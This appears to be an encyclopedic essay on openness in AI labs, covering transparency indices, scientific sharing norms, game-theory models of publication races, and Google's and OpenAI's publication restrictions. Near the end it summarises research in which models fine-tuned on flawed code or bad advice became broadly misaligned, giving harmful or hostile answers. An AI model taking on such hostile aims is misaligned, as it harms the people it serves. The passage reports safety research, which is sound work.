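# Openness in AI research labs: its benefits, its conflicts with security, and how it is maintained

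## What openness means in an AI lab

Openness in an artificial intelligence lab is the extent to which the lab lets other people know what it builds, how it builds it and what it finds out. Most of the relevant labs are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek in China. They train models, which are programs whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers, called weights, that are adjusted during training on text, images and other data. Anyone who has a model's weights can run the model and alter it. A frontier developer is a company whose models are among the world's most capable.

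Many founders of AI labs came from academic computer science, where researchers publish their results and expect others to do the same. They brought an openness norm, a shared expectation that an institution discloses information unless somebody states a reason to withhold it. The labs now withhold much that they would once have published, because competitors can copy a published method and people with bad intentions can use it.

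A lab's openness is defined by what it discloses, to whom, and when. *Clopen AI* (Krakovna, 2016) pointed out that no single scale runs from openness to secrecy, and that a lab can decide separately about each aspect of its work. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) described the debate as one over which elements of a system a developer discloses, to whom, and under what conditions. Timing also matters, since a disclosure can come too late to be useful.

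### What, to whom and when

An AI lab can disclose very different kinds of information. It can publish its ideas in papers and release the source code that implements them, its training data, and the resulting model weights. It can share what it has learned from testing about what its models can do and some of the ways they can do harm. It can report incidents that happen after release. It can also disclose its plans, including which model comes next and what test result would make it hold one back.

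*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) divides transparency into 100 items and gives 13 companies a point for each item they disclosed adequately. Thirty-four items concern the resources that go into a model, 30 the model and its release, and 36 its use and effects. Some are predictable, such as the size of the training data, but few people would think to ask for others, such as the water a training run consumed or the organisation chart of the teams that built the model.

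A checklist of what companies disclose can miss differences in how much detail they give. Twelve of the 13 companies published results from tests of their model's capabilities, but only two of them, AI21 Labs and IBM, published the code and prompts needed to repeat the tests. None published how far the test questions overlap with the training data, so readers cannot tell whether a high score reflects ability or earlier exposure to the questions.

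Openness depends on who is told as much as on what is shared. The audience may be colleagues on other teams, vetted outsiders such as contracted testers, governments, or the public. A lab may well tell a contracted tester things it conceals from most of its own staff. Wan and colleagues score public disclosure, so a lab that briefed a government in detail and published nothing would score badly on their Index. Private disclosure is also hard to see from outside. Five of the 13 companies name the parties they contract to assess risk. Readers cannot tell whether the other eight have no outside assessment or don't disclose it.

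The timing of disclosure also matters. Wan and colleagues gave a company the point for risk evaluation only if it tested its model before release and published the results with the model. The four companies that qualified were AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI. Results published a year later may still be useful to science, but they cannot help a hospital that had to decide before then whether to buy the model. A lab can also stop disclosing information it used to disclose. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published figures for training compute (the amount of calculation used in training), energy and carbon emissions in 2024, but none of these in 2025.

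### Weights without data, safety reports without weights

DeepSeek and Anthropic are each fairly open where the other is closed. DeepSeek's R1 is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone may download its weights. Smith and colleagues record that DeepSeek also released the training methods but not the training data. Anthropic keeps the weights of Claude 4 private and gives customers access through a service it controls, but it publishes long accounts of the model's risks and the safeguards against them. The figures below, from Wan and colleagues, give the share of items in each category for which a company earned the point.

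| Category | DeepSeek-R1 | Claude 4 | Average of 13 companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic information about the model | 75% | 25% | 38% |
| Training compute | 44% | 0% | 26% |
| Properties of the training data | 20% | 0% | 15% |
| How the company acquired the data | 17% | 25% | 31% |
| Risks | 20% | 60% | 32% |
| Safeguards built into the model | 20% | 80% | 37% |
| Monitoring after release | 0% | 57% | 43% |

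DeepSeek earned its points on compute by disclosing its hardware, its compute provider, the length of its final training run and how it divides computing power among its teams. Anthropic disclosed none of this, but it published risk evaluations at release and was one of only three companies, with IBM and OpenAI, to publish evidence on whether its safeguards work. Neither DeepSeek nor Anthropic said much about where its data came from.

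Neither company submitted a report to the Index, so Wan and colleagues compiled both records from public documents. A bigger problem is that every item counts for one point, and publishing the model's weights is a single item. The two companies tie at 50% on access to the model, although one of them gave the whole model away. The Index is useful for seeing which kinds of information a company withholds, but it is a poor measure of how much any single disclosure matters.

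The scores show that releasing a model's weights implies little about how open a company is in other respects. Five of the 13 companies released the weights of their flagship model. Two of these, IBM and AI21 Labs, averaged 81 points out of 100. The other three, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, averaged 30, which is below the mean for all 13 companies. Only IBM released code that outsiders could use to train the model as well as run it. Smith and colleagues report that critics use the term "open-washing" for companies that promote themselves as open while withholding what a serious examination would need.

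### Technical and strategic information

The items can also be grouped by how a recipient can use them. Technical information helps someone build or run a system, and Krakovna included research papers, data and source code in this category. Strategic information helps someone predict or judge what the lab will do. Her examples were a lab's goals, forecasts and timelines, and the composition of its ethics board.

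The case for disclosure is different for strategic and technical information. Krakovna, drawing on the philosopher Nick Bostrom, argues that openness about strategic information is probably beneficial in both the short and the long run. Openness about technical information is good in the short run but may do harm later by intensifying the race between developers. On this view, a lab should be more open about its intentions than about its methods, at least once its systems become powerful.

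Krakovna thought papers and data were more essential to research than code and less dangerous to share, since it is hard to reconstruct a working system from a paper. A lab could also publish the part of its code that specifies a system's goal and withhold the part that achieves it, so that the public could check the goal without getting a working system.

Parts of this are out of date after ten years. Weights are not on her list, but people now argue about them most, because anyone who receives them doesn't have to reconstruct the model. Data is the least disclosed subject in the Index, which she might not have expected. Wan and colleagues attribute this partly to copyright lawsuits, which are unrelated to the danger of sharing data. The line between technical and strategic information is also not always clear. The public can use the results of a test for dangerous capabilities to judge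 how worried to be, but an attacker may be able to use them to choose a model.

### Scientific norms, licences and regulators

The idea that researchers should share their results is much older than AI. The American sociologist Robert Merton gave the classic statement of it in *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942), which described four norms that he thought bound scientists. They should judge claims by impersonal criteria, hold findings in common, act disinterestedly and subject every belief to scrutiny. He called the second norm "communism", meaning common ownership in a broad, non-political sense. He argued that findings belong to the community because scientists produce them by working together and building on earlier work, and that the discoverer is entitled only to recognition and esteem.

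Secrecy therefore violates the norm, whatever the motive. Merton's example was Henry Cavendish, who kept important discoveries to himself, apparently out of modesty. Colleagues admired his talent but still thought he had done something wrong. Even selfish scientists have a reason to follow the norm, because they get credit for a result only by publishing it. Merton thought the history of bitter disputes over who made a discovery first was to be expected under this system. Publication also lets rival experts check a claim, which he thought explained the rarity of fraud better than any special honesty among scientists.

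Merton called this norm incompatible with treating technology as private property. He quoted an American court's view that an inventor "may withhold the knowledge of [an invention] from the public." Some scientists, including Einstein, had responded by patenting their work to make sure that the public could use it.

This norm differs from open-source licensing, though people often confuse the two. Only an owner can grant a licence, so licensing presupposes the property right that Merton wanted to shrink. The Open Source Initiative's definition, the one most people cite, requires that anyone be free to use an AI system for any purpose and to study, modify and share it. Smith and colleagues note that the definition accepts "sufficiently detailed information" about the training data in place of the full data. A lab could satisfy Merton's norm by publishing a complete paper without granting any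 licence, and it could also release a model on generous terms while explaining almost nothing about what it learned in making it.

An AI system can have an open-source licence and still be out of reach of most people, because the data, computing infrastructure and expertise needed to run it are elsewhere. Tshilidzi Marwala, rector of the United Nations University, makes this point in his foreword to *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, by Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues (2026).

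Transparency towards a regulator is different again, because a regulator wants information to decide whether to act and can often do so without anyone else seeing it. A lab might hand over its trade secrets (information that is valuable because rivals lack it, and that the owner takes reasonable steps to protect) on condition that the regulator keeps them confidential. The lab would then be fully transparent to the regulator while violating Merton's norm. Transparency towards a regulator and openness in Merton's sense overlap where the law requires disclosure to the public. Several jurisdictions now require companies to draft and publish risk thresholds, the levels of danger at which they would, for example, decline to release a model. Wan and colleagues found that seven of the 13 companies they studied had disclosed some.

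### From the promise of 2015 to the position in 2026

OpenAI's own documents give the clearest record of how the norm changed inside one lab. When it launched as a non-profit in December 2015, OpenAI (2015) promised to strongly encourage its researchers to publish, "whether as papers, blog posts, or code", and to share any patents with the world. Both commitments are close to Merton's position. But the founding statement was looser than people tend to remember, since it did not require researchers to publish and did not mention weights or training data. Fortune (2015), reporting the launch the same day, contrasted the plan with existing commercially tied research, which was often published as papers but still followed commercial interests.

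In its tax return for 2016, OpenAI stated a wish to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way" (Willison, 2026, *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*). This promised openness about strategic information as well as research results. OpenAI dropped the wording in 2018.

On an undated mission page from when it had a staff of 60, OpenAI pledged not to "keep information private for private benefit", but expected to create formal processes, in the long term, for keeping technologies private on safety grounds. Its charter extended this expectation to publishing in general. The charter dates from the spring of 2018; Clark (2018) called it recently published when testifying for OpenAI before the US House of Representatives that April. In it, OpenAI said that it still published most of its research, but predicted that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing".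 It did not give commercial rivalry as a reason for publishing less. It also expected that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) disclosed that the model was a Transformer (the standard design for language models), that it was trained on public and licensed data to predict the next word or word fragment, and that it was then refined using human feedback. The report gave no further details of the architecture, the model's size, the hardware, the training compute, the construction of the dataset or the training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". The first of those reasons is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's earlier pledge about private benefit. OpenAI did say that it planned to share more technical detail with additional third parties, though not with the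 public. Those third parties could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of transparency.

One graph in OpenAI's GPT-4 report shows how a lab can publish a result while withholding a key detail. OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's final loss, a measure of its errors in prediction, from much smaller models that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It published the form of the rule, *L(C) = aC^b + c*, where *C* is the training compute, *a* and *b* are constants fitted to the small models, and *c* is the error that no amount of compute removes. The graph's horizontal axis sets GPT-4's own compute to 1, so readers can see that the prediction was accurate but not how much compute the model took. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) used the graph and earlier scaling laws to estimate that GPT-4 has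 on the order of 17 trillion parameters, assuming, among other things, that errors on computer code and on ordinary language are comparable.

The same report came with an extensive system card, a document on a model's tests, risks and safeguards, and the combination has lasted. In the 2025 Index, Wan and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 model 0% on compute, data properties and basic model information, but 60% on risks and 80% on safeguards built into the model. OpenAI had predicted roughly this division in 2018.

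Across the industry, 12 of the 13 companies published capability results but only four published risk results at release, so heavier disclosure on safety is limited to a few developers. The average score in the Index rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. Some of that fall comes from changes in measurement. Wan and colleagues made several items stricter, 55 of the 100 items were new, and only seven companies submitted their own reports, compared with 14 the year before. Among the six companies present in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI went from first and second in 2023 to last and second to last in 2025, which the changes to the items don't explain as easily.

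In late 2026 the leading developers publish system cards, and some also publish risk reports, in which they use evidence to argue how dangerous their models are. Training methods mostly stay private, and some models are never released outside the company. OpenAI's current statement of principles is consistent with this. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) made no commitment to publish research and described the company's early worry about releasing the weights of GPT-2 as misplaced. He did promise that OpenAI would be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change". The 2018 charter was also public, so readers could immediately check for changes. Euronews (2026) compared the two documents and found that the new one had no counterpart to OpenAI's old commitment to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious rival that came close to building human-level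 AI first.

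## Why labs share research and why they stop

Most academic scientists publish their work, although no central authority makes them. Heesen (2017), in *Communism and the Incentive to Share in Science*, cites surveys in which over 90% of scientists recognised the norm of sharing that Merton described. Slightly fewer follow it, but still most. Heesen, a philosopher of science, thinks this needs little special explanation, because scientists who want credit usually get more of it by publishing. Strevens (2015), in *Scientific Sharing, Communism, and the Social Contract*, argued instead that each scientist would do better not to share, and that sharing rests on something like an agreement. The disagreement matters for AI companies because they benefit much less from credit than academics do.

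### Credit for being first

Both philosophers start from the priority rule, by which the first scientist to publish a result gets all the credit and the second gets none. As Merton saw, this rule gives scientists a reason to publish finished work. The incentive to publish unfinished work is mixed, because a scientist who publishes a partial result gets credit for that part but also gives every rival the starting point for the next one.

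In one of Heesen's examples, Schawlow and Townes published the theory of the laser and then lost the race to build one, at least partly because their paper spurred on other teams. Galileo avoided this problem in 1610 by announcing an observation of Saturn as an anagram, which let him later prove the date of his claim without revealing the observation to his rivals in the meantime.

Heesen modeled this choice as a game in which several scientists race to complete a project's stages in order. A scientist who completes a stage can publish the result, which earns credit for that stage and any earlier ones still unpublished but lets everyone else move on to the next stage. The scientist can also keep the result secret and start the next stage alone.

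The time each stage takes is random and "memoryless", meaning a scientist who has worked on a stage for a year without success is no closer to finishing than one who has just started. Heesen supports this seemingly unrealistic assumption with studies in which scientists' output of papers and patents fits the pattern quite well.

### A race with two stages

Suppose two equally fast labs are working on a project with two equally difficult stages, and one lab has just finished stage one. Being the first lab to finish stage two is worth 1, and being the first to publish stage one is worth *s*.

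If the leading lab publishes, it collects *s*. Both labs then start stage two together, and each has an even chance of winning the payoff of 1. The expected value of publishing is therefore *s* + 0.5.

If the leading lab waits, it works on stage two while its rival is still on stage one. The labs are equally fast and progress is memoryless, so the leader is as likely to finish stage two before the rival finishes stage one as the other way round. In the first case the leader publishes everything and gets *s* + 1. In the second case the rival publishes stage one and takes *s*, and the leader is left with an even chance of the 1, worth 0.5. The expected value of waiting is

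0.5(*s* + 1) + 0.5(0.5) = 0.5*s* + 0.75.

Publishing is better when *s* + 0.5 is greater than 0.5*s* + 0.75, which is when *s* is greater than 0.5.

| Credit for stage one (*s*) | Value of publishing | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.25 |

An academic who gets as much credit for stage one as for stage two (*s* = 1) should publish, but a firm that earns nothing until it has a product (*s* = 0) should wait.

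The calculation assumes that the rival publishes as soon as it catches up. This is reasonable because by then the rival has no lead to protect and would only risk losing *s* by holding back. If *s* is zero, the rival has no reason to prefer either choice, and its choice doesn't affect the leader's prospects.

The threshold of 0.5 is specific to two equal labs. In *Re-incentivizing Discovery*, Banerjee, Goel and Krishnaswamy (2016) analysed essentially the same game with labs of different ability. They found that when the stages are equally difficult, every lab has reason to share as long as the reward for an earlier stage is at least a certain fraction of the reward for a later one. That fraction is the strongest lab's share of the field's total ability. With ten equal labs it is only 0.1, because one of nine rivals will probably catch up soon and a secret doesn't stay valuable for long.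 If one lab has 80% of the ability, it is 0.8, so a dominant lab has the most to gain from secrecy.

Whether scientists share also depends on the relative difficulty of the stages. In one of Heesen's examples, two equal scientists get 16 points for each stage, but the second stage takes a third as long as the first. If both publish, each expects 16 points. A scientist who withholds while the other publishes expects 17, so both end up withholding. Withholding gains a point because a scientist who has finished the hard stage can finish the easy one before the other catches up.

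Heesen's condition for sharing is that credit is proportional to difficulty, or that early stages earn more credit relative to their difficulty than later ones. He proved that under this condition the only equilibrium is for everyone to publish every stage, whatever the number of scientists and stages. In an equilibrium, nobody can do better by changing strategy alone. Heesen also showed that scientists don't have to work out the equilibrium to reach it. If they occasionally try the other strategy and keep it when it earns more credit, they will almost always end up sharing.

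He concedes that his condition can fail when the scientist who "puts it all together" gets an outsized share of the credit. This is normal for a company, since customers pay for the finished product.

Secrecy also slows research. Banerjee and colleagues considered a long project in which only the last stage is rewarded. Every lab then keeps its progress secret and repeats the others' work, so the project takes longer by a factor roughly proportional to the number of labs. But sharing isn't always faster. *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems* (2016) points out that when partial results earn credit, some researchers may drop out after the easy stages, whereas they would have stayed to the end if only a complete solution had counted. An important problem can then take longer to solve.

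### When sharing needs an agreement

Strevens was concerned with more than publishable results. According to Heesen, he argues that the priority rule makes scientists keep their data, experimental techniques and early hypotheses secret until they have made a discovery, and that their interest matches society's only after that. Much of this material earns no credit by itself, so Heesen's mechanism doesn't apply to it.

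In Strevens's model, it is also possible that nobody makes the discovery, so sharing can benefit everyone by making success more likely. That can't happen in Heesen's game, because somebody always finishes and one scientist's gain is another's loss.

An example with invented numbers shows why this calls for an agreement. Suppose two labs each have an independent 50% chance of ever making a discovery, and the other lab's information would raise a lab's chance to 70%. If both would succeed, each is equally likely to be first.

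| | Lab A makes the discovery first | Lab B makes the discovery first |
|---|---|---|
| Neither shares | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Both share | 45.5% | 45.5% |
| Only A shares | 32.5% | 52.5% |

Two competing labs both prefer mutual sharing to mutual secrecy, but each improves its own chances of success by withholding, whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which individually sensible choices leave everyone worse off. Strevens's solution is a social contract under which scientists expect each other to share.

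*Openness Norms in AGI Development*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applied both models to the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across most kinds of thinking. It tentatively concluded that Strevens's model fits better, because most of the reward probably goes to whoever completes the last step. But his contract leaves the labs' relative chances of winning unchanged only if shared information speeds them all up about equally. A lab that believes it is ahead will expect to give more than it receives, so it will have little reason to sign. The post suggests a narrower contract covering only safety research, which is less likely to change who wins. That seems more realistic, although some safety techniques also make models more useful and would be harder to include.

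Heesen suggested testing his theory against Strevens's by looking at who complains when a scientist withholds results. In Heesen's game, withholding is a mistake that helps the scientist's direct competitors and hurts researchers on nearby projects who are waiting for the answer, so those researchers should complain the loudest. If sharing is a contract, as in Strevens's theory, the direct competitors should complain, since they are the ones cheated.

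Neither theory gives companies much reason to share with academics. An essay in Nautilus notes that industry can learn and profit from academic findings, while academics often can't learn from industry. This puts companies in the position of lab B in the bottom row of the table. The essay's author and a colleague proposed some kind of requirement that companies share their research, since much of it builds on publicly funded work. The essay acknowledges the difficulty that businesses often fund research because they can keep the profits from it.

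### Google's rules on publication

Companies do benefit from publishing. It helps them recruit researchers, whose careers depend on papers, and builds their reputation for good research. When others adopt a company's methods or models, outside developers can also improve its technology for free. In the two-stage race, these benefits add to *s*. The value of stage two is the profit from a product that rivals cannot yet match, so publishing becomes less attractive as products become more lucrative.

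For years Google behaved as if *s* were high. Jeff Dean, then its head of AI, ran his department like a university and encouraged researchers to publish often. According to a Washington Post report excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Shared AI Knowledge With the World*, they published nearly 500 studies from 2019 to February 2023, when Dean told them to hold off sharing their work. This was three months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT.

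Google's new policy let researchers publish a paper only after the company had had a chance to use the findings in products. Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up* attributes the change partly to concern that Google's papers had helped OpenAI develop ChatGPT. The policy is almost the same as the waiting strategy in the two-stage race, in which a lab keeps stage one private until it has finished stage two, then publishes.

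The timing of Google's policy change is harder to explain. OpenAI's success meant that Google had a smaller share of the field's ability than it had seemed to. In the model of Banerjee and colleagues, that should have made Google more willing to publish. The likely explanation is that ChatGPT raised the value of stage two. A better language model had been mostly an academic achievement, but now it was a product with a very large market.

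Google merged DeepMind and Google Brain in 2023. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the combined lab, Google DeepMind, had tightened its rules on publishing research. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), the newspaper's sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists, who described a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers also often had to convince several staff members that a paper was worth publishing, according to the extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). One current researcher could not imagine the company publishing its work on the transformer design now.

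An embargo gives Google six months to use a finding before it is published. The researchers can still claim credit afterward if nobody else has published it first. But DeepMind blocked some papers entirely. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* says that these included papers with sensitive information about Gemini, Google's main family of models, and comparisons that made Gemini look bad. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that the lab also held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. According to ITdaily, it did so because it didn't want to appear hostile.

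Papers that criticise the company's products do not fit neatly into the two-stage race. Knowing that Gemini did badly on a test doesn't help a competitor build much. Google withholds such results because publishing them would harm its reputation, so *s* is negative and no embargo is long enough to make publishing worthwhile.

DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing research and was updating its policies so that its teams could keep contributing to the wider research community. According to ITdaily, DeepMind acknowledged that the policy had changed. Its reply doesn't contradict the main claims, but those claims come from anonymous scientists, some of whom had left the company and may have been unhappy with it.

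Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, one of the critics The Next Web quoted, heads Iris.ai, a company that builds AI tools for scientists. She worried that researchers across industries would lose access to DeepMind's work. Her company uses such research more than it competes with DeepMind, so Heesen's theory predicts complaints like hers, although one critic is very little evidence.

### Whether secrecy drives researchers away

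If publishing helps a lab recruit, restricting it should make recruitment harder. ITdaily reports that one scientist told the Financial Times that being unable to publish is "a career killer", and that some left DeepMind directly because of it.

*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports figures that seem to support this. The data company Zeki tracked 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at ten companies using public information. DeepMind hired 49% of those recruited in Europe, the Middle East and Africa in 2022–23, but only 18.6% in 2025–26. Worldwide, it hired about 12 people for every one who left in the second quarter of 2023, and about two in the third quarter of 2026. Zeki's founder noted that the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules.

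The departures may have had other causes. Nolan's sources at DeepMind mentioned large cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, low morale, and the attraction of shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before those companies go public. The destinations of those who left also fit poorly with the theory that they wanted to publish more freely. In the past 12 months, 25% went to Anthropic and 14% to OpenAI, neither of which is known for publishing its methods. Someone who wanted to publish freely would be more likely to go to a university.

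The restrictions may still have mattered by making DeepMind less distinctive. A researcher who accepts secrecy anyway may as well choose the employer offering the most valuable shares. If so, secrecy puts a lab at less of a disadvantage with researchers once its competitors have also stopped publishing.

### How much companies publish

The share of papers at leading AI conferences with at least one industry author rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020. But across AI research as a whole, company researchers still take part in only a small minority of papers, according to Poleg's *Share of AI Papers with Corporate Authors*, which used a large index of publications up to 2025.

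Neither figure isolates the few labs that train the most capable models. When Google announced its new policy, it had published nearly 500 studies since 2019, or more than a hundred a year. OpenAI's website listed 161 papers going back to 2016, according to Fox Business, or roughly 23 a year. OpenAI was a much smaller organisation for most of that time, so its lower count doesn't prove that its researchers were more secretive. More recently, the journal Science ran a news story headlined "AI's top startups are barely publishing their research", which is excerpted on the blog Roughly Daily.

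Labs also leave more out of their papers than they used to. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, size, dataset size or training time of several of their most resource-intensive models. Counting published papers can't show how much a company withholds, because the company can remove details that a competitor could use, and its reviewers can stop other papers from being published at all. There is strong evidence that leading labs disclose less about their best models, but nobody outside these companies knows how much research they suppress.

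### Why some companies give models away

Some companies spend large sums training a model and then let anyone download it, which is odd if secrecy is profitable. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, describes how Meta came to do this. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its Llama model to approved researchers and officials. Somebody leaked them within about a week. Meta tried at first to have the copies taken down, but in July it released Llama 2 for anyone to download. Outside developers produced many variants, and Meta later reported nearly 350 million downloads of its Llama models.

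A company behind the leaders gives up less by releasing its model's weights. Open-weight models tend to be less capable than the best closed ones, and a company cannot charge much for exclusive access to the second-best model. By giving it away, the company can still attract users and developers and get others to build on its design. It can also hurt its competitors. Björkegren cites research finding that open-weight models compete with closed models for the same customers and cost 70–90% less to use than closed models of equal ability.

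Investors may see it this way too. Björkegren found some indication that shares in American technology firms closely associated with AI do worse around open releases than around closed ones, but he considers the results too noisy for firm conclusions.

The same company can be open with one model and closed with another. Google releases the weights of its Gemma models but not of Gemini, and OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss but not of its leading models. This is easier to explain if the choice depends on whether a model is worth selling exclusively than if it depends on the company's values.

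### Safety or commerce

Labs that stopped publishing often cite safety. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist, made the most prominent statement of this view in a 2023 interview with The Verge, reported by Fox Business. He said OpenAI had been wrong to share its research so widely. He argued that open-sourcing AGI makes no sense if it is going to be "extremely, unbelievably potent", and that this would be obvious to everyone within a few years.

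The argument gives OpenAI a reason to withhold methods even when its current model is harmless, since the methods help others build the next one. But it doesn't explain very well why OpenAI started withholding them when it did. OpenAI was already planning for human-level AI in its 2018 charter, when it still published most of its research.

It is hard to tell from timing alone whether labs stopped sharing research for safety or commercial reasons, because models became more useful and more dangerous at the same time. OpenAI published the code and weights of GPT-1. It released GPT-2 in stages, out of concern that people would use it for purposes such as influence campaigns, and eventually released the full version. From GPT-3 onwards, it kept the weights and training procedures private. The earlier safety concern led only to a delay, while the lasting closure began with models that some observers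 said had become economically useful. Those observers noted that secrecy also lets a company keep more of the value its models create.

The details of the rules are better evidence of a lab's motives than their dates. Google's 2023 policy let researchers publish a finding after Google had a chance to use it in a product. Using a dangerous finding in a product doesn't make it safe to publish, but it does reduce the finding's commercial value as a secret. The same is true of waiting six months, unless the company uses the time to fix a particular flaw. Suppressing an unflattering comparison with a competitor protects only the company.

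OpenAI's release of gpt-oss is more ambiguous, because it fits both the safety explanation and the competitive one. The model was far more capable than GPT-3, whose weights OpenAI had withheld years before, so the company was not following a fixed limit on how capable an open model could be. Other developers had already released similar models, so a defender of the safety explanation can argue that one more added little risk. But for the same reason, OpenAI had little to gain by keeping its own model secret.

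Commerce explains the secrecy about methods better, in my judgement of the evidence above, but it doesn't explain every restriction.

ITdaily and Fox Business describe companies protecting something they wanted to sell. But Sherwood News reported that in 2026 Anthropic limited the full version of its Mythos model to a small group of trusted partners because it was so good at finding security flaws in software. Keeping a finished model from paying customers costs a company money, at least in the short run, so safety is the more natural explanation for Anthropic's decision.

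## What others gain when a lab is open

Most of the drawbacks of disclosure fall on the lab, but many of the benefits go to others. Outsiders can check the lab's claims and build on its research, the public can hold it to account, and rivals can use what it reveals to agree on common rules. Some people also expect openness to spread power over AI more widely, although this is more disputed.

### Checking a company's claims

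Outsiders need enough of the underlying material to repeat a lab's work before they can check its claims, and open weights often provide it. In *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*, Taylor and McCoy compared how well different models predict text and found that Meta's Llama Scout did substantially worse than models with far fewer active parameters (the weights a model uses at each step). They could test Scout without Meta's cooperation because Meta had released the weights.

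Outsiders also need to know what else the company tried. In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) describe how a company can mislead people without faking anything, by choosing which results and data to release. In one example, Facebook employees reported in a paper that hate speech fell substantially after the company banned several key accounts. Facebook had banned them in response to a surge during the 2020 protests, when hate speech rose and then fell on all platforms, so it might have fallen anyway. Bak-Coleman and colleagues suspect that some of Facebook's measures failed, but they know of no published Facebook research on such failures and cannot tell.

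The number of unpublished attempts matters because some useless measures will appear to work by chance. Suppose a company tests 20 measures that do nothing, and each test has a 5% chance of a false positive. The chance that at least one measure seems to work is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. If the company publishes only that one, readers can check every line of the analysis and still reach the wrong conclusion.

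Sharing data doesn't solve the problem if the company is the only source. Researchers in Social Science One, a data-sharing programme with Meta, waited almost two years for their dataset. After they had produced several papers, it emerged that the data left out nearly half of the users with identified political preferences. Bak-Coleman and colleagues see no sign that this was deliberate, but the researchers had no independent data that could have revealed the error sooner.

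A company can also control the conditions of a study. Meta and a group of academics studied the effects of Meta's platform on the 2020 US election. They registered their plans in advance, which is meant to stop researchers from hiding unwelcome results. It later emerged that Meta had introduced 63 temporary measures that reduced harmful content during the study. The paper's reviewers didn't know about these measures, so they couldn't take them into account.

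A study's conclusions also depend on its standard of proof. When Meta's researchers looked for benefits to well-being, they accepted results with a *p*-value below 0.1, meaning that chance alone would produce a result at least as strong less than 10% of the time. The election researchers corrected for the number of tests they ran. They found a 2.6% reduction in votes for Trump among people who left the platform, but reported it as not significant because the correction raised the *p*-value from 0.015 to 0.076. Correcting for multiple tests is good practice, but the same result would have counted as an effect under the looser standard Meta used for benefits.

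Most of this evidence comes from social media. AI models are easier to check in one respect, since anyone with access to a model can test it directly. But outsiders can't check a lab's claims about training by testing the model, and most labs don't release the code and prompts needed to repeat their internal tests. Bak-Coleman and colleagues suggest that journals require independent ethical approval for company studies, and perhaps registration, which would give some idea of how much research companies leave unpublished. That would help, although a company could still look at its data before deciding whether to register a study.

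### Building on published research

Published research saves other people from repeating work, and downloadable weights let them alter a model and examine its internal workings. In *Open Science, Closed Models* (2026), Trišović and Sivaloganathan traced the use of 590 AI models through 104,226 scientific papers from 2018 to 2025. They estimate that 64% of the papers only referred to a model, 20% used one unchanged and 16% extended one, for example by training it further. In 83% of the papers with no identified funding, the model that the paper engaged with most had downloadable weights.

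Scientists rely heavily on open-weight models, but these figures can't show how much of the research would have happened without them. Trišović and Sivaloganathan also point out that a paper can meet every open-science requirement by sharing its data and code, even if it depends on a closed model that nobody can inspect or rerun. Other researchers then can't find out why the result holds.

Safety research is a good example of what access to weights adds. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. They used OpenAI's paid service for customising models, without having the weights. They also found a weaker version of the effect in an open-weight model from Alibaba's Qwen family.

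In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues used open-weight models to make the effect easier to study. They trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models on narrow sets of bad advice, such as incorrect medical advice, and had another model grade their answers to unrelated questions. Up to 40% of the answers were misaligned, meaning they expressed harmful aims or values, and 99% were coherent, compared with 67% in the earlier open-weight experiment. The effect appeared even in a model with 0.5 billion parameters, which a university can easily afford to study.

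In a companion paper, *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Soligo, Turner and colleagues compared a Qwen model's internal activity when it gave misaligned answers with its activity when it gave acceptable ones. The average difference was a direction in the model's internal space. Removing that direction greatly reduced the misaligned behaviour, including in copies of the model trained on different bad advice. A customer who can only send questions to a model and read its answers can't do this experiment.

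Access through a company's service was enough to discover the problem, but the researchers needed weights to study its cause and test a remedy. Both groups made the models misbehave on purpose, and the open-weight models were much smaller than the leading closed ones. The remedy may not work as well on a larger model that has developed bad behaviour by accident.

### Holding a lab to account

Disclosure makes a lab accountable only if someone notices a problem in what the lab discloses and someone then makes the lab change. Paris and Rismani (2025), in *When Openness Fails*, draw on system safety, a branch of engineering that treats safety as a property of a whole system, including its users and the institutions around it. A car with perfectly working brakes can still crash if its self-driving software applies them too late. Similarly, they argue, a model's licence and published components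 don't determine what people can do with it.

In one fictional example, an organisation releases a language model for a minority dialect, including the weights, code and training data, so that speakers can adapt it. The speakers may not know that "open source" means they can change the model. They may lack the money or expertise to do so, or face restrictive regulations. Even if local institutions adapt the model once, they may be unable to maintain it without the original developer's help.

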